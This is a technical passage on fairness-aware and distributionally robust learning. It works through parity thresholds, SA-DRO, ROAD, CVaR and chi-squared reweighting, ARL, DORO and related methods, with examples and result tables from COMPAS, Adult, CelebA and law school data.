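A result on decision thresholds gives a better idea of what happens with noisy data. Without a parity requirement, the most accurate lender approves everyone whose probability of repaying exceeds one half. With parity, according to *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024), the thresholds become

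$$T_A=\frac12+\frac{t}{2p_A},\qquad T_B=\frac12-\frac{t}{2p_B}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the groups' shares and the lender picks $t$ to bring the approval rates together. With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, B's threshold moves four times as far as A's. If $t=0.08$, for instance, the thresholds are 0.55 and 0.30. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) gives the reason, which is that small shifts cost less accuracy, and accuracy matters most where most of the people are.

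Both groups' approval rates can therefore change. The majority's influence on them varies, and the theorem describes the extreme case. In the lending example, every probability is 0 or 1, and parity requires $t=0.2$. A's threshold rises to 0.625, which changes no decisions, while B's falls to zero, so the lender must choose at random among B's applicants who will not repay.

### How far the weights must move

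Giving B more weight in the loss does not help while that weight stays below one half. If B's weight is $w$ and the common rate is $r$, the error in the example is $(1-w)(0.3-r)+w(r-0.1)$, so raising $r$ by one point changes the error by $2w-1$ points. When $w$ is below one half, the error falls as $r$ rises, so the best rate remains 30% even if B's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.45.

The same threshold applies when an adversary chooses the weights. At any common rate above 20%, B has the higher error, so the adversary gives B as much weight as it can. If that maximum is below one half, the learner still does best at 30%. Once it exceeds one half, the best rate jumps to 20%, where both groups have an error of 10% and the adversary's choice no longer matters. The lender then makes 10 mistakes instead of 4, wrongly rejecting 8 people in A and wrongly approving 2 in B, but B's error rate halves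 to 10%.

With a chi-squared ball around the actual shares (0.8, 0.2), the distance to equal weights is

$$0.8\Bigl(\frac{0.5}{0.8}-1\Bigr)^2+0.2\Bigl(\frac{0.5}{0.2}-1\Bigr)^2=0.1125+0.45=0.5625$$

so the adversary has no effect on the rate unless the radius exceeds 0.5625. A ball around equal weights, like FairDRO's, would give 20% at any radius above zero.

This calculation simplifies by assuming that the penalty enforces exact parity and that the lender knows every label. When labels are uncertain, the weights replace $p_A$ and $p_B$ in the threshold formula, and the common rate can shift gradually instead of jumping.

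### SA-DRO

Lei and colleagues call their remedy sensitive attribute-based distributionally robust optimisation, or SA-DRO. It keeps the parity penalty and takes the worst case over the groups' proportions:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q:\,d(q,p)\le\rho}\ \sum_a q_a R_a(\theta)+\lambda\,D(\hat Y,A)$$

Here $p$ holds the groups' actual shares, $d$ is a distance between weightings (chi-squared in the experiments), and $D$ measures how strongly predictions depend on the group. Training alternates between the two players, a procedure called projected gradient descent-ascent:

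1. Start with the weights $q$ at the actual shares.
2. Take a gradient step that lowers the weighted loss plus the penalty.
3. Take a gradient step on $q$ in the opposite direction, which shifts weight towards groups with higher loss.
4. If $q$ has left the ball, replace it with the nearest point inside, and return to step 2.

The penalty may also depend on $q$, though a plain difference between two groups' positive rates does not. Step 3 accounts for any such dependence. The published pseudocode multiplies each person's loss by $q_a/n$, but the formula above requires $q_a/n_a$, where $n_a$ is the size of the person's group. An implementation that follows the pseudocode literally counts group size twice and gives a small group far too little weight.

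Lei and colleagues tested SA-DRO on samples of COMPAS and Adult in which they set the majority's share to 80% (non-white defendants in COMPAS, men in Adult). The results below are for neural networks with a penalty that estimates the gap in positive rates from predictions smoothed by kernel density estimation (KDE).

| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Parity gap | Majority predicted negative | Minority predicted negative |
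|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, no penalty | 68.0% | 28.7 points | 46.0% | 74.7% |
| COMPAS, penalty | 66.8% | 2.7 points | 46.3% | 49.0% |
| COMPAS, SA-DRO | 66.0% | 0.9 points | 61.6% | 62.5% |
| Adult, no penalty | 85.1% | 18.3 points | 74.0% | 92.3% |
| Adult, penalty | 83.2% | 2.3 points | 75.0% | 77.3% |
| Adult, SA-DRO | 82.5% | 1.2 points | 83.4% | 84.6% |

With the penalty alone, the majority's rate hardly moved and the minority's moved almost all the way to it. With SA-DRO, the rates met close to the midpoint of the two original rates, which is 60.4% on COMPAS and 83.2% on Adult. The simplified calculation also gives the midpoint, which is 20% for rates of 30% and 10%. Logistic regression with a different penalty showed the same pattern. The strength of the worst case was 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. If that number is the chi-squared radius, it is above the 0.5625 threshold for 80/20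 data.

Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points in all four comparisons. The neural network's drop of 0.8 points on COMPAS amounts to six more errors among 750 test records, which could be noise. The shifts in the prediction rates are much too large to be explained that way.

An experiment on celebrity photographs shows how strongly a parity penalty can pull predictions towards the majority group. The task was to predict a person's sex, with hair colour as the sensitive attribute, and 80% of the sample was blond. The penalty raised the share of non-blond people classified as women from 57.3% to 98.8%, while overall accuracy barely changed.

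Whether moving predictions towards the majority's hurts the minority depends on what the predictions are used for. On COMPAS, the penalty alone raised the share of white defendants predicted to reoffend from 25% to 51%, while SA-DRO raised it only to 37.5%. On Adult, the penalty alone raised the share of women predicted to have a high income from 7.7% to 22.7%, compared with 15.4% under SA-DRO. If that prediction gave access to credit, many women would prefer the "biased" model trained with the penalty alone. SA-DRO protects a small group from errors, but this does not always give the group more favourable decisions.

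### One model for several institutions

The majority's influence has practical consequences in federated learning, where several institutions ("clients") train a shared model without pooling their records. If a client's majority group is a minority across the network, theशared model is tuned to the other clients' populations. Lei and colleagues divided Adult among four clients, with 80% women at client 1 and 20% at the others, and divided the photographs among five clients in a similar way. The table gives accuracy. Where training included a penalty, it was the KDE penalty.

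| Training | Adult, client 1 | Adult, others | Photographs, client 1 | Photographs, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model, no penalty | 82.5% | 90.3% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Shared model, penalty | 74.8% | 89.9% | 65.6% | 88.8% |
| Shared model, SA-DRO | 79.3% | 89.6% | 69.0% | 88.1% |
| Separate models, penalty | 79.0% | 88.2% | 69.7% | 87.6% |

With the penalty alone, client 1 did worse than if it had trained its own fair model, so it had no reason to take part. SA-DRO recovered most of that loss. Lei and colleagues write that it beat client 1's local model, but it did so in only one of their four comparisons (two datasets and two penalties), and by 0.3 points. Client 1's parity gap also grew on Adult, from 2.2 to 4.1 points with this penalty and from 1.4 to 5.5 with the other. On the photographs, SA-DRO could do little about the damage because nearly all of it came from parity itself,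 as hair colour and sex are closely related in this dataset.

Two of the same researchers later took a different approach in *pFedFair* (Lei, Gong and colleagues, 2025), which trains a shared model for accuracy and lets each client fit a fair version that stays close to it. The paper shows that clients with the same rule linking features to labels share one best classifier when fairness is ignored, but may need different ones under parity if their majority groups differ. On Adult, the client with the unusual population reached 84.7% accuracy with a parity violation of 0.031. With a shared fair model it reached 81.9% and 0.104, and with its own fair model 81.9% and 0.037. The comparison did not include SA-DRO.

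Separate rates can also leave the groups with unequal approval rates overall. In the lending example, suppose a second branch has 20 applicants from A and 80 from B, with the same repayment rates as before. Its best common rate is 10%, while the original branch approves 30%. Each branch approves both groups at the same rate, but together they approve 26 of 100 applicants from A and only 14 of 100 from B.

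### What the soft penalty leaves open

Taturyan and colleagues point out that SA-DRO guarantees no particular level of parity, because it penalises the gap without limiting it. They tested an SA-DRO-style objective on a mixture of ready-made logistic regressions, alongside their own method, which keeps the overall positive rate near a chosen target whatever the group mix. The SA-DRO-style version kept the rate almost constant as the group mix changed, but far from the target. The same happened when they trained on census data from California and tested on 11 other states.

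SA-DRO was not designed to meet this target, so missing it is hardly a failure. The result on COMPAS is more worrying, because the smallest gap came from a model that gave everyone the same score, and that score changed with the random seed. Combining a parity penalty with a worst case over group weights can therefore equalise rates across groups while the common rate depends on the random seed.

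### ROAD: parity in regions nobody has named

Equal overall rates can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose a lender approves 60% of young applicants in group A and 40% in group B, but 40% of older applicants in A and 60% in B. If half of each group is young, both groups have an approval rate of 50%, so demographic parity holds despite a 20-point gap between A and B in both age groups.

Grari, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *On the Fairness Road*, use the term "local fairness" for small gaps between groups within comparable parts of the population. For example, approval rates may differ between ages, but people of the same age should have similar chances whatever their group. When they examined a model trained for equal overall rates on Adult and COMPAS, its gaps varied widely between ten-year age bands and tended to be largest in bands with few people or a lopsided group mix.

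A developer could name the categories in advance and penalise the gap in each. But people disagree about which jobs, for example, are comparable, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. ROAD (Robust Optimization for Adversarial Debiasing) therefore looks for the regions during training. It builds on an older method in which a second network $g$ tries to guess a person's group from the model's prediction, and the model earns a reward for making this hard. ROAD adds a weight $r_i$ for each person:

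$$\min_f\ \max_r\ \frac1n\sum_i \ell\bigl(f(x_i),y_i\bigr)-\lambda\Bigl[\frac1n\sum_i r_i\,\ell_A\bigl(g(f(x_i)),a_i\bigr)+\frac{\tau}{n}\sum_i r_i\log r_i\Bigr]$$

The guessing loss $\ell_A$ is low for people whose predictions reveal their group, so the adversary gains by putting weight on them. The weights apply only to the fairness term; the prediction loss and the training of $g$ use the unweighted data.

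This is a sample-level set, since each person can have a separate weight, but it has no fixed radius. Instead, the last term discourages uneven weights, and $\tau$ sets how strongly. A large $\tau$ brings back the ordinary penalty on the whole population. At $\tau = 0$, the adversary can put all its weight on single examples, and on COMPAS this produced a model that made the same prediction for everyone.

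ROAD also requires the weights to average one *within each group*, which keeps the groups' shares fixed. If they only had to average one overall, the larger group could receive too much weight. Suppose the model is already fair, so that $g$ can do no better than predict the groups' shares of 0.8 and 0.2. Its predictions are then more accurate for members of A because A is larger. Under the weaker rule with $\tau=1$, the adversary would give each member of A a weight of 1.18 and each member of B a weight of 0.29, so most of the fairness effort would fall on A. With the within-group rule, every weight is one. Grari and colleagues saw the same effect on law school data in which one group was about four times as large as the other. Without the within-group rule, the two groups' weights did not overlap, and local fairness was worse.

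The method has two variants. BROAD, the simpler one, uses an exact formula for the best weights:

$$r_i=\frac{e^{-\ell_i/\tau}}{\frac{1}{n_{a_i}}\sum_{j:\,a_j=a_i}e^{-\ell_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the guessing loss for person $i$. If a group had two members, with losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and $\tau=0.5$, their weights would be 1.66 and 0.34. These weights can change abruptly during training, and two similar people may get very different ones. The ROAD variant computes the weights with a small neural network that takes a person's features and group as input. Similar people then tend to get similar weights, so the adversary concentrates on regions instead of scattered individuals. A very flexible network would behave like BROAD, and on the law school data a simple one worked better.

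### Results and a blind spot

Grari and colleagues compared ROAD and BROAD with five other methods on COMPAS, the law school data (1,823 applicants) and German credit records (1,000 people). They kept only models with an overall parity gap below 5 points and measured the largest gap in any subgroup defined by age band and gender. ROAD gave the best combinations of accuracy and local fairness in most cases, while BROAD was less consistent. On COMPAS, subgroups with larger gaps also had larger average weights, as intended.

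A further test on the law school data varied the definition of the subgroups. ROAD and the ordinary adversarial method both had an accuracy of 60% and an overall gap of 2 points, compared with 72% and 44 points for a model without any fairness training. ROAD had the smaller worst gap under almost all of the 12 definitions, with the exception of the one that used the broadest age bands. Both methods lost 12 points of accuracy in reducing the overall gap, but ROAD's local improvement required no further loss.

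The subgroup figures are noisy because a subgroup in the law school and credit data could have as few as 20 people. If 10 of them come from each group and both groups have a true approval rate of 50%, the measured gap has a standard error of 22 percentage points, so the largest of several such gaps will look bad even if the model is perfectly fair.

ROAD can also miss local gaps, as the lending example shows. The guessing network receives the prediction but not the applicant's age. The lender approves half of each group, so the decision gives no information about the group, and the guessing loss is the same for everyone within a group. Because the weights average one in each group, no choice of weights changes the objective, and the 20-point gaps go unpenalised. ROAD can only act on local gaps if the overall distribution of predictions also differs between groups. A model with equal approval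 rates may still give the groups different underlying scores, which is probably why ROAD helped in the experiments.

### Which part faces the worst case

SA-DRO applies its worst case to the prediction loss, and ROAD applies it to the fairness penalty. SA-DRO therefore guards against a change in group proportions that would increase the prediction loss of a common rate tuned to the current majority. It does not address gaps at particular ages, because its penalty compares whole groups and its adversary cannot reweight people within them.

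ROAD looks for those gaps, but the majority still has more influence on its predictions because its prediction loss is the ordinary average. Under a strong penalty, it would still give the 30% rate in the 80/20 example. ROAD also keeps the groups' shares fixed, but a change in those shares alone does not affect parity, because the gap between two approval rates does not depend on the groups' sizes as long as the people within each group stay the same. In a test on later census data, where the share of men had fallen from 66% to 53%, ROAD still balanced accuracy and equalised odds better than the methods it was compared with. Grari and colleagues mention that a second set of weights, on the prediction loss, could also protect accuracy when proportions change, but they left it out to keep the method simple.

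## Reweighting individual samples without group labels

ROAD's adversary reweights individuals, but its fairness penalty still requires each person's group, which developers often don't know. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) cites a US rule that generally bars lenders from asking applicants about their race, religion or sex, except to check compliance with fair-lending law.

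Without group labels, an adversary cannot shift weight between groups, but it can still change the weight of each person's record. If it has enough freedom, it can put all the weight on any group above a certain size, even one that nobody recorded. A model with a low loss under the worst weighting must then have a low loss on every such group. However, most of the possible weightings do not correspond to any social group, and the worst one may put its weight on unrelated hard cases.

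### Two limits on individual weights

Suppose that $n$ people have losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$, and let $w_i$ be person $i$'s relative weight, so that $w_i=2$ counts the person twice. The adversary chooses nonnegative weights with an average of one to make $\frac1n\sum_i w_i\ell_i$ as large as possible. Two limits on its choice are common:

- A chi-squared ball requires $\frac1n\sum_i (w_i-1)^2\le\rho$. This is the ball from the earlier sections, applied to people instead of groups.
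- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) requires $w_i\le 1/\alpha$ for everyone. The adversary then gives the highest losses as much weight as it can, so the worst case is the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of losses. With $\alpha=0.2$, it gives a weight of 5 to the worst fifth and zero to everyone else.

To see why these limits protect groups, take a group with a share $p$ of the data, where $p\ge\alpha$. Putting all the weight on this group means giving each member a weight of $1/p$ and everyone else zero. CVaR allows this, because $1/p\le1/\alpha$. The chi-squared distance of this weighting from equal weights is

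$$p\Bigl(\frac1p-1\Bigr)^2+(1-p)(0-1)^2=\frac1p-1$$

so a ball of radius $1/\alpha-1$ allows it too. The worst fraction $\alpha$ of losses also comes from a share $\alpha$ of the people, so the ball contains the CVaR weighting as well. For every group with a share of at least $\alpha$,

$$R_g\ \le\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\ \le\ \text{worst case over the chi-squared ball}$$

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) and *Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) prove this chain for a larger ball, of radius $(1/\alpha-1)^2$, and *Contextures* (2025) restates it. Hashimoto and colleagues introduced that radius in their work on fairness without group labels. It comes from bounding every squared change by the largest possible one instead of averaging them. For a minimum share of 20%, the radius is 16 instead of 4, and for 5% it is 361 instead of 19.

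The developer still has to know the minimum share. Li and colleagues suggest estimating it with a survey that protects privacy. Each participant flips a coin and answers truthfully on tails. On heads, a second flip determines the answer, so no single answer reveals anyone's sex with certainty. If a fraction $\beta$ of participants answer "female", the estimated share of women is $2\beta-\tfrac12$. For example, if 35% answer "female", the estimated share is 20%.

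### The dual form

The adversary's problem over $n$ weights reduces to a problem with a single unknown, a threshold $\eta$:

$$\max_{w}\ \frac1n\sum_i w_i\ell_i=\min_{\eta}\ \Bigl\{\eta+\sqrt{1+\rho}\ \Bigl(\frac1n\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+^2\Bigr)^{1/2}\Bigr\}$$

Here $(\ell_i-\eta)_+$ is the amount by which a loss exceeds the threshold $\eta$, or zero if it does not. Losses below $\eta$ have no effect, and the worst-case weight of each other sample is proportional to the amount by which its loss exceeds $\eta$. Hashimoto and colleagues write $\sqrt{1+2\rho}$ instead of $\sqrt{1+\rho}$, but this does not match their definition of the ball. The corresponding formula for CVaR is $\min_\eta\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+\}$.

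For example, suppose ten people have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and the minimum share is 20%. CVaR averages the two highest losses, which gives 0.95. For the chi-squared ball of radius 4, the best threshold is about 0.78. The worst-case weights are 62% on the highest loss, 33% on the next and 4% on the third, for a worst-case loss of 0.96. Setting the other seven losses to zero would change neither figure.

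The dual makes training simple because the developer can fix $\eta$, minimise the average of $(\ell_i-\eta)_+^2$ by ordinary gradient descent, and then try other values of $\eta$. For convex losses, a binary search finds the best value.

### How loose the bound can be

The bound can be far above any group's actual loss. In the 100-person example, the model makes 8 errors about the 80 people in group A and 6 about the 20 people in group B. A minimum share of 20% covers both groups.

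| Adversary's set | Worst-case error | Group B's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 14% | 20% |
| All mixtures of the two groups | 30% | 100% |
| CVaR with $\alpha=0.2$ | 70% | about 35% |
| Chi-squared ball, radius 4 | 83% | about 38% |
| Chi-squared ball, radius 16 | 100% | about 43% |

(For CVaR and the larger ball, several weightings are equally bad, and the table assumes that the adversary treats people with the same loss alike.)

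At radius 4, the adversary gives each misjudged person a weight of about 6 and each correctly judged person about 0.2. Group B's share of the weight rises only to 38%, because 8 of the 14 errors are in group A, which has a lower error rate but more people.

Nearly all of the variation in the losses that the adversary can exploit lies within the groups. With errors counted as 1 and correct answers as 0, the variance of the losses is 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.1204. The difference between the groups accounts for 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.0064 of this, or about 5%.

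The bound is tight in the opposite case, where people in the same group have about the same loss and the groups differ. In an example from Hashimoto and colleagues, a model fits a single number to two groups centred on −1 and 1, with 10% of the people in the second group. Minimising the average absolute distance gives a number close to −1. Their robust version gives a number close to 0, which minimises the loss of whichever group is worse off.

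### With a count of errors, the worst case ranks models by their average

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that when the loss counts classification errors, the sample-level worst case ranks models in the same order as their average error, as long as the worst case is below 100%. Every error has a loss of 1, so shifting weight from one error to another changes nothing, and the worst case depends only on the overall error rate $e$. For a chi-squared ball, it is $e+\sqrt{\rho\,e(1-e)}$ until this reaches 1.

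The four models from the first section show what this means for groups:

| Model | Average error | Worst case at radius 4 | Worst group's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 83% | 30% |
| Two errors shifted to A | 14% | 83% | 20% |
| Better for both | 9% | 66% | 25% |
| Levelled down | 30% | 100% | 30% |

The second model is much better than the first for group B, but the sample-level objective cannot tell them apart.

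Smooth training losses such as cross-entropy are larger for a confident mistake than for a narrow one, but Hu and colleagues showed that this helps only to a limited extent. For models with a single numerical output, any solution of the robust problem also solves an ordinary average-loss problem with a steeper loss function, which gives more weight to large errors. With unlimited data and no restriction on the model, at least one robust solution makes the same decisions as the most accurate classifier for the training distribution. A steeper loss can still change the decisions of a restricted model, so robust training could help in particular cases.

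They attribute the problem to the adversary's ability to weight each data point independently, and propose giving every data point in a category the same weight, as a group-level uncertainty set does. On census records, with the two income classes as the categories, ordinary training and sample-level robust training both had an error of 30.4% under the worst change in the class proportions. Shared weights lowered this to 19.1%, while the average error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%.

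### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues were mainly interested in services that retrain on their own users' data. In their model, a group's expected number of users in the next round is

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k)+b_k$$

where $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the number in round $t$, $b_k$ the number of newcomers, and $\nu(R_k)$ the fraction who stay, which falls as the group's loss $R_k$ rises.

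Even a fair starting point can be unstable. Suppose one group needs the value −1 and the other needs 1, with $N$ users in each group. The model gives everyone the same number, each user's loss is the squared distance between that number and the value they need, and a user with loss $x$ stays with probability $e^{-x}$. Minimising the average loss sets the number to 0, so both groups have a loss of 1 and about 37% of each group stay.

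Now suppose one group has, by chance, $N+d$ users and the other $N-d$. The offered number moves by $d/N$ towards the larger group, whose loss falls to about $1-2d/N$. Of its $d$ extra users, $0.37d$ stay, and about another $0.74d$ users stay because of the lower loss. The excess is therefore about $1.10d$ in the next round and keeps growing, so under average-loss training a chance difference in size becomes a lasting advantage for the larger group.

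Hashimoto and colleagues proved that a group's share of users stays above a chosen minimum if the group's loss is low enough in every round. For example, suppose the minimum share is 20%, the group supplies 25% of newcomers and no group retains more than 90% of its users. If the total number of users is at most ten times the number of newcomers per round, it is enough for 87.5% of the group to stay each round. A robust worst-case loss low enough to imply this retention guarantees the result without group labels. But if the robust loss is a loose bound on the group's loss, it may fail to give the guarantee even when the group is safe, and they acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify in practice.

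They simulated the process with two groups and a linear classifier. One boundary classified both groups well, but the boundary that was best for one group alone was right only half the time on the other. With average-loss training, the minority's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs. With the robust objective, it stayed at about 80%. In a separate test of unequal group sizes, a minority with only 1% of the data still had an accuracy of 75%.

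### The autocomplete study

The same researchers then tested the idea on people typing with an autocomplete system. They used 366,361 tweets, which an earlier study had sorted by estimated dialect into African-American and Standard-American English. They trained language models on each of five mixes of the two dialects, from 10% to 90% African-American English, once with the average loss and once with the robust objective. For each of the ten resulting systems, 50 crowdworkers copied ten tweets in one dialect and 50 did so in the other, which gave 1,000 survey responses. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system.

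Hashimoto and colleagues used these answers to estimate satisfaction and retention for other mixes of dialects, then simulated how the user base would change. The robust objective raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.70 to 0.85. The figures for Standard-American English fell only slightly.

This evidence from real users is encouraging but limited. No one left a service, since the feedback loop was simulated from stated intentions. Participants also typed in an assigned dialect, which they may not have spoken. Oddly, the minority ended up more satisfied than the majority. Comments suggested that people especially valued slang completion, which the training loss did not measure.

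Hashimoto and colleagues warn against using the method for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions. The people with the highest losses may differ from the demographic groups harmed by historical bias, and the method cannot enforce fairness to those groups. Much of the later testing has nevertheless used criminal records and law school data.

### Adversarially reweighted learning

Lahoti and colleagues tried to make the adversary's choices more like groups. In adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), the adversary cannot set each weight freely. It is a small model $f$ that takes a person's features and true label and returns a number between 0 and 1, from which the method calculates the weight

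$$\lambda_i=1+n\,\frac{f(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_j f(x_j,y_j)}$$

Training alternates between the learner, which lowers the weighted loss, and the adversary, which changes $f$ to raise it. The added 1 keeps every example's weight above zero.

The adversary can only pick out regions that $f$ can describe. If a model often rejects qualified applicants from one part of a city, for example, a simple function of address and label can find them. Mislabelled records scattered at random do not form such a region, so the adversary cannot easily concentrate weight on them. A more flexible adversary could find smaller regions but might also fit outliers. A linear adversary worked best in Lahoti and colleagues' experiments.

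They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The table gives the AUC for the worst-off group and then for the smallest group. The robust method is Hashimoto and colleagues' chi-squared version, with its threshold tuned for the best overall AUC.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Chi-squared robust training | ARL |
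|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.867 / 0.875 | 0.869 / 0.933 | 0.881 / 0.942 |
| Law school | 0.790 / 0.824 | 0.683 / 0.729 | 0.798 / 0.832 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.674 / 0.774 | 0.616 / 0.704 | 0.658 / 0.785 |

ARL beat the sample-level ball on all three datasets and ordinary training on two. On the third, COMPAS, the worst-off group's AUC was 1.6 points lower than with ordinary training. Lahoti and colleagues suggest this is because the groups there are harder to identify. A linear model could predict a person's race from the other data with 90% accuracy on Adult and 94% on the law school data, but only 61% on COMPAS. These are raw accuracies, though, and where one group is much larger than the other, always guessing that group would also score well.

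Much of the smallest group's large gain on Adult probably came from rebalancing the two income classes. Only 23% of the people in the data have high incomes, and ARL gave high weights even to those it already classified correctly. Weighting people by the rarity of their group raised the smallest group's AUC only to 0.883, but weighting by the rarity of their group and label together raised it to 0.932, close to ARL's 0.942.

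### What happens to parity

Lahoti and colleagues aimed to help the worst-off group rather than equalise groups. They compared ARL with MinDiff, which uses group labels to penalise differences in false positive rates. MinDiff left gaps of 2 to 5 points between the sexes, but its AUC for the worst-off group on Adult was 0.835, lower than 0.881 for ARL and 0.867 for ordinary training. On the law school data, MinDiff was slightly better than ARL for the worst-off group.

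Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Iyer (2021), in *Fair Machine Learning Under Limited Demographically Labeled Data*, measured ARL's parity directly. They trained logistic regressions on Adult, with men and women as the groups. Their average odds difference is the mean of the gaps in true and false positive rates. For two groups and two classes, it equals the conditional accuracy gap (DCA).

| Training | Balanced accuracy | DCA | Gap in positive predictions |
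|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.2% | 15.6 points | 30.3 points |
| ARL, no group labels | 82.0% | 14.6 points | 28.9 points |
| Reweighting, labels for 0.1% | 82.1% | 10.6 points | 25.4 points |
| BiFair, labels for 0.1% | 81.8% | 7.8 points | 22.3 points |
| Reweighting, all labels | 81.9% | 6.6 points | 19.9 points |

ARL's DCA was only one point better than ordinary training's, and its standard deviation across runs was 1.3 points. Using a very small number of group labels improved DCA more. For the 0.1% version of reweighting, Ozdayi and colleagues used about 20 labelled people to train a model to predict everyone else's sex. They then weighted the data so that sex and income were statistically independent. BiFair, their own method, instead learns weights for the whole training set that reduce the gap among the labelled people.

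The contrast was weaker on bank marketing data with age groups. ARL lowered the DCA from 8.6 to 7.7 points, slightly better than the 8.3 points from reweighting with 0.1% of the labels. With 1% of the labels, reweighting reached 4.3 points. ARL also lowered balanced accuracy by two points.

A sample-level method can also achieve near-perfect parity by making uninformative predictions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior*, trained models to predict yes-or-no outcomes in the law school data with a squared-error loss. Under the chi-squared objective, which is meant to protect the worst-off, the largest gap between groups fell from 0.073 to 0.001, while ARL left it at 0.073. The chi-squared models predicted about one half for everyone, which gives every group a loss of about 0.25. Under ordinary training, even the worst-off group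 had a loss of only 0.198, so this is an extreme case of levelling down.

The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) reports that better worst-case performance sometimes also improves equalised odds, but that experiments show it does not reliably improve parity.

### Outliers

An adversary that upweights high-loss samples will also upweight mislabelled and anomalous records. Without group labels, a wrongly recorded outcome can look just like an unusual person for whom the model predicts poorly. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether a method could both protect unknown groups and resist outliers.

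Zhai and colleagues showed the problem on COMPAS. Chi-squared and CVaR training both did worse than average-loss training, and their test accuracy fluctuated sharply from one pass through the data to the next. The researchers then trained a model and removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, doing this five times in total and leaving 4,049 of the 5,049 training examples. On the remaining data, both robust methods became accurate and stable. When the researchers then flipped 20% of the labels at random, average-loss training became only slightly less accurate, but the robust methods became inaccurate and unstable again.

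In each batch, DORO ignores the small fraction $\varepsilon$ of samples with the highest losses and applies the robust objective to the rest. The table gives test accuracy for the worst-off group, with four overlapping groups on COMPAS and 16 on each of the other datasets.

| Training | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
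| CVaR with DORO | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| Chi-squared ball | 67.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| Chi-squared ball with DORO | 69.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

DORO improved both robust methods on all three datasets, although some of the differences are within the noise. The largest gains over average-loss training were on the celebrity photographs in CelebA, but overall accuracy there fell from 95.0% with average-loss training to 83.9% with the chi-squared ball and 82.2% with the ball and DORO together.

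These results still required group labels, because Zhai and colleagues used labels in the validation data to pick the model with the best worst-group accuracy. None of the label-free selection rules they tried was satisfactory. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the data, but CVaR worked best with $\alpha=0.1$ and the chi-squared ball with $\alpha=0.3$. At those settings, the bound derived above no longer covers the smallest groups.

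DORO has a guarantee for contaminated data, but it can be very weak. The bound on the worst group's risk includes the term $3\sigma\alpha^{-1}\sqrt{\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)}$, where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared loss of every model in the class. For a minimum group share of $\alpha=20\%$ and $\varepsilon=1\%$, this term is about $1.5\sigma$. With zero-one loss, $\sigma$ can be as large as 1 if the class includes very bad models, and the bound on the error then exceeds 100%.

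### Label-free methods since 2024

Wang and colleagues' own method, VFair, does not need even a minimum group share. It reduces the standard deviation of individual losses while trying to keep the average loss from rising. If everyone had the same loss, every possible group would too. For two groups with shares $p_A$ and $p_B$, the variance between the groups is $p_Ap_B(R_A-R_B)^2$, which cannot exceed the total variance $\sigma_\ell^2$ of the individual losses. So

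$$|R_A-R_B|\ \le\ \frac{\sigma_\ell}{\sqrt{p_Ap_B}}$$

In the 100-person example, this limits the gap to 87 points, when the actual gap is 20.

VFair worked best when the loss measured the size of an error. On COMPAS with squared error, the largest gap between groups fell from 0.025 to 0.009 and the worst group's loss fell from 0.245 to 0.238, while the average barely changed. On the law school data, the gap fell only from 0.073 to 0.066.

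Wang and colleagues found little improvement in classification accuracy. The variance of the 0–1 error across samples is $e(1-e)$, where $e$ is the overall error rate, so moving errors from one group to another changes neither this variance nor Hu and colleagues' worst case. But on CelebA, VFair raised the worst group's F1 score from 70.2 to 75.7 and reduced the largest gap from 19.4 to 14.4 points, without lowering the overall score.

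Li and colleagues keep the minimum share but question whether the people with the highest losses should always get the most weight. Their method, intrinsic reweighting, works as follows:

1. Find the fraction $\alpha$ of examples in the batch with the highest losses, and average their gradients. This average shows how the model would have to change to reduce those losses.
2. Give each example a weight proportional to the inner product of its own gradient with that average, or zero if the product is negative.
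3. Update the model with these weights.

An easy example can receive weight if learning from it also helps with the hard ones, and a hard example gets none if its gradient points the other way. A variant removes outliers by clustering the gradients instead of discarding the examples with the highest losses. It performed better than DORO and ARL on COMPAS and CelebA.

The table compares the main method with older ones on four groups, defined by sex and race in the first three datasets and by sex and age in CelebA. Each cell gives overall accuracy, then the worst group's accuracy.

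| Training | Adult | Law school | COMPAS | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared ball | 76.3 / 69.7 | 79.9 / 56.1 | 54.9 / 47.7 | 52.2 / 45.9 |
| CVaR | 75.1 / 69.9 | 75.0 / 57.1 | 53.4 / 48.8 | 69.0 / 64.8 |
| Blind Pareto Fairness | 82.1 / 76.9 | 87.0 / 75.9 | 59.9 / 56.4 | 92.9 / 90.3 |
| Intrinsic reweighting | 84.4 / 79.8 | 87.2 / 77.4 | 66.3 / 64.6 | 92.4 / 91.1 |
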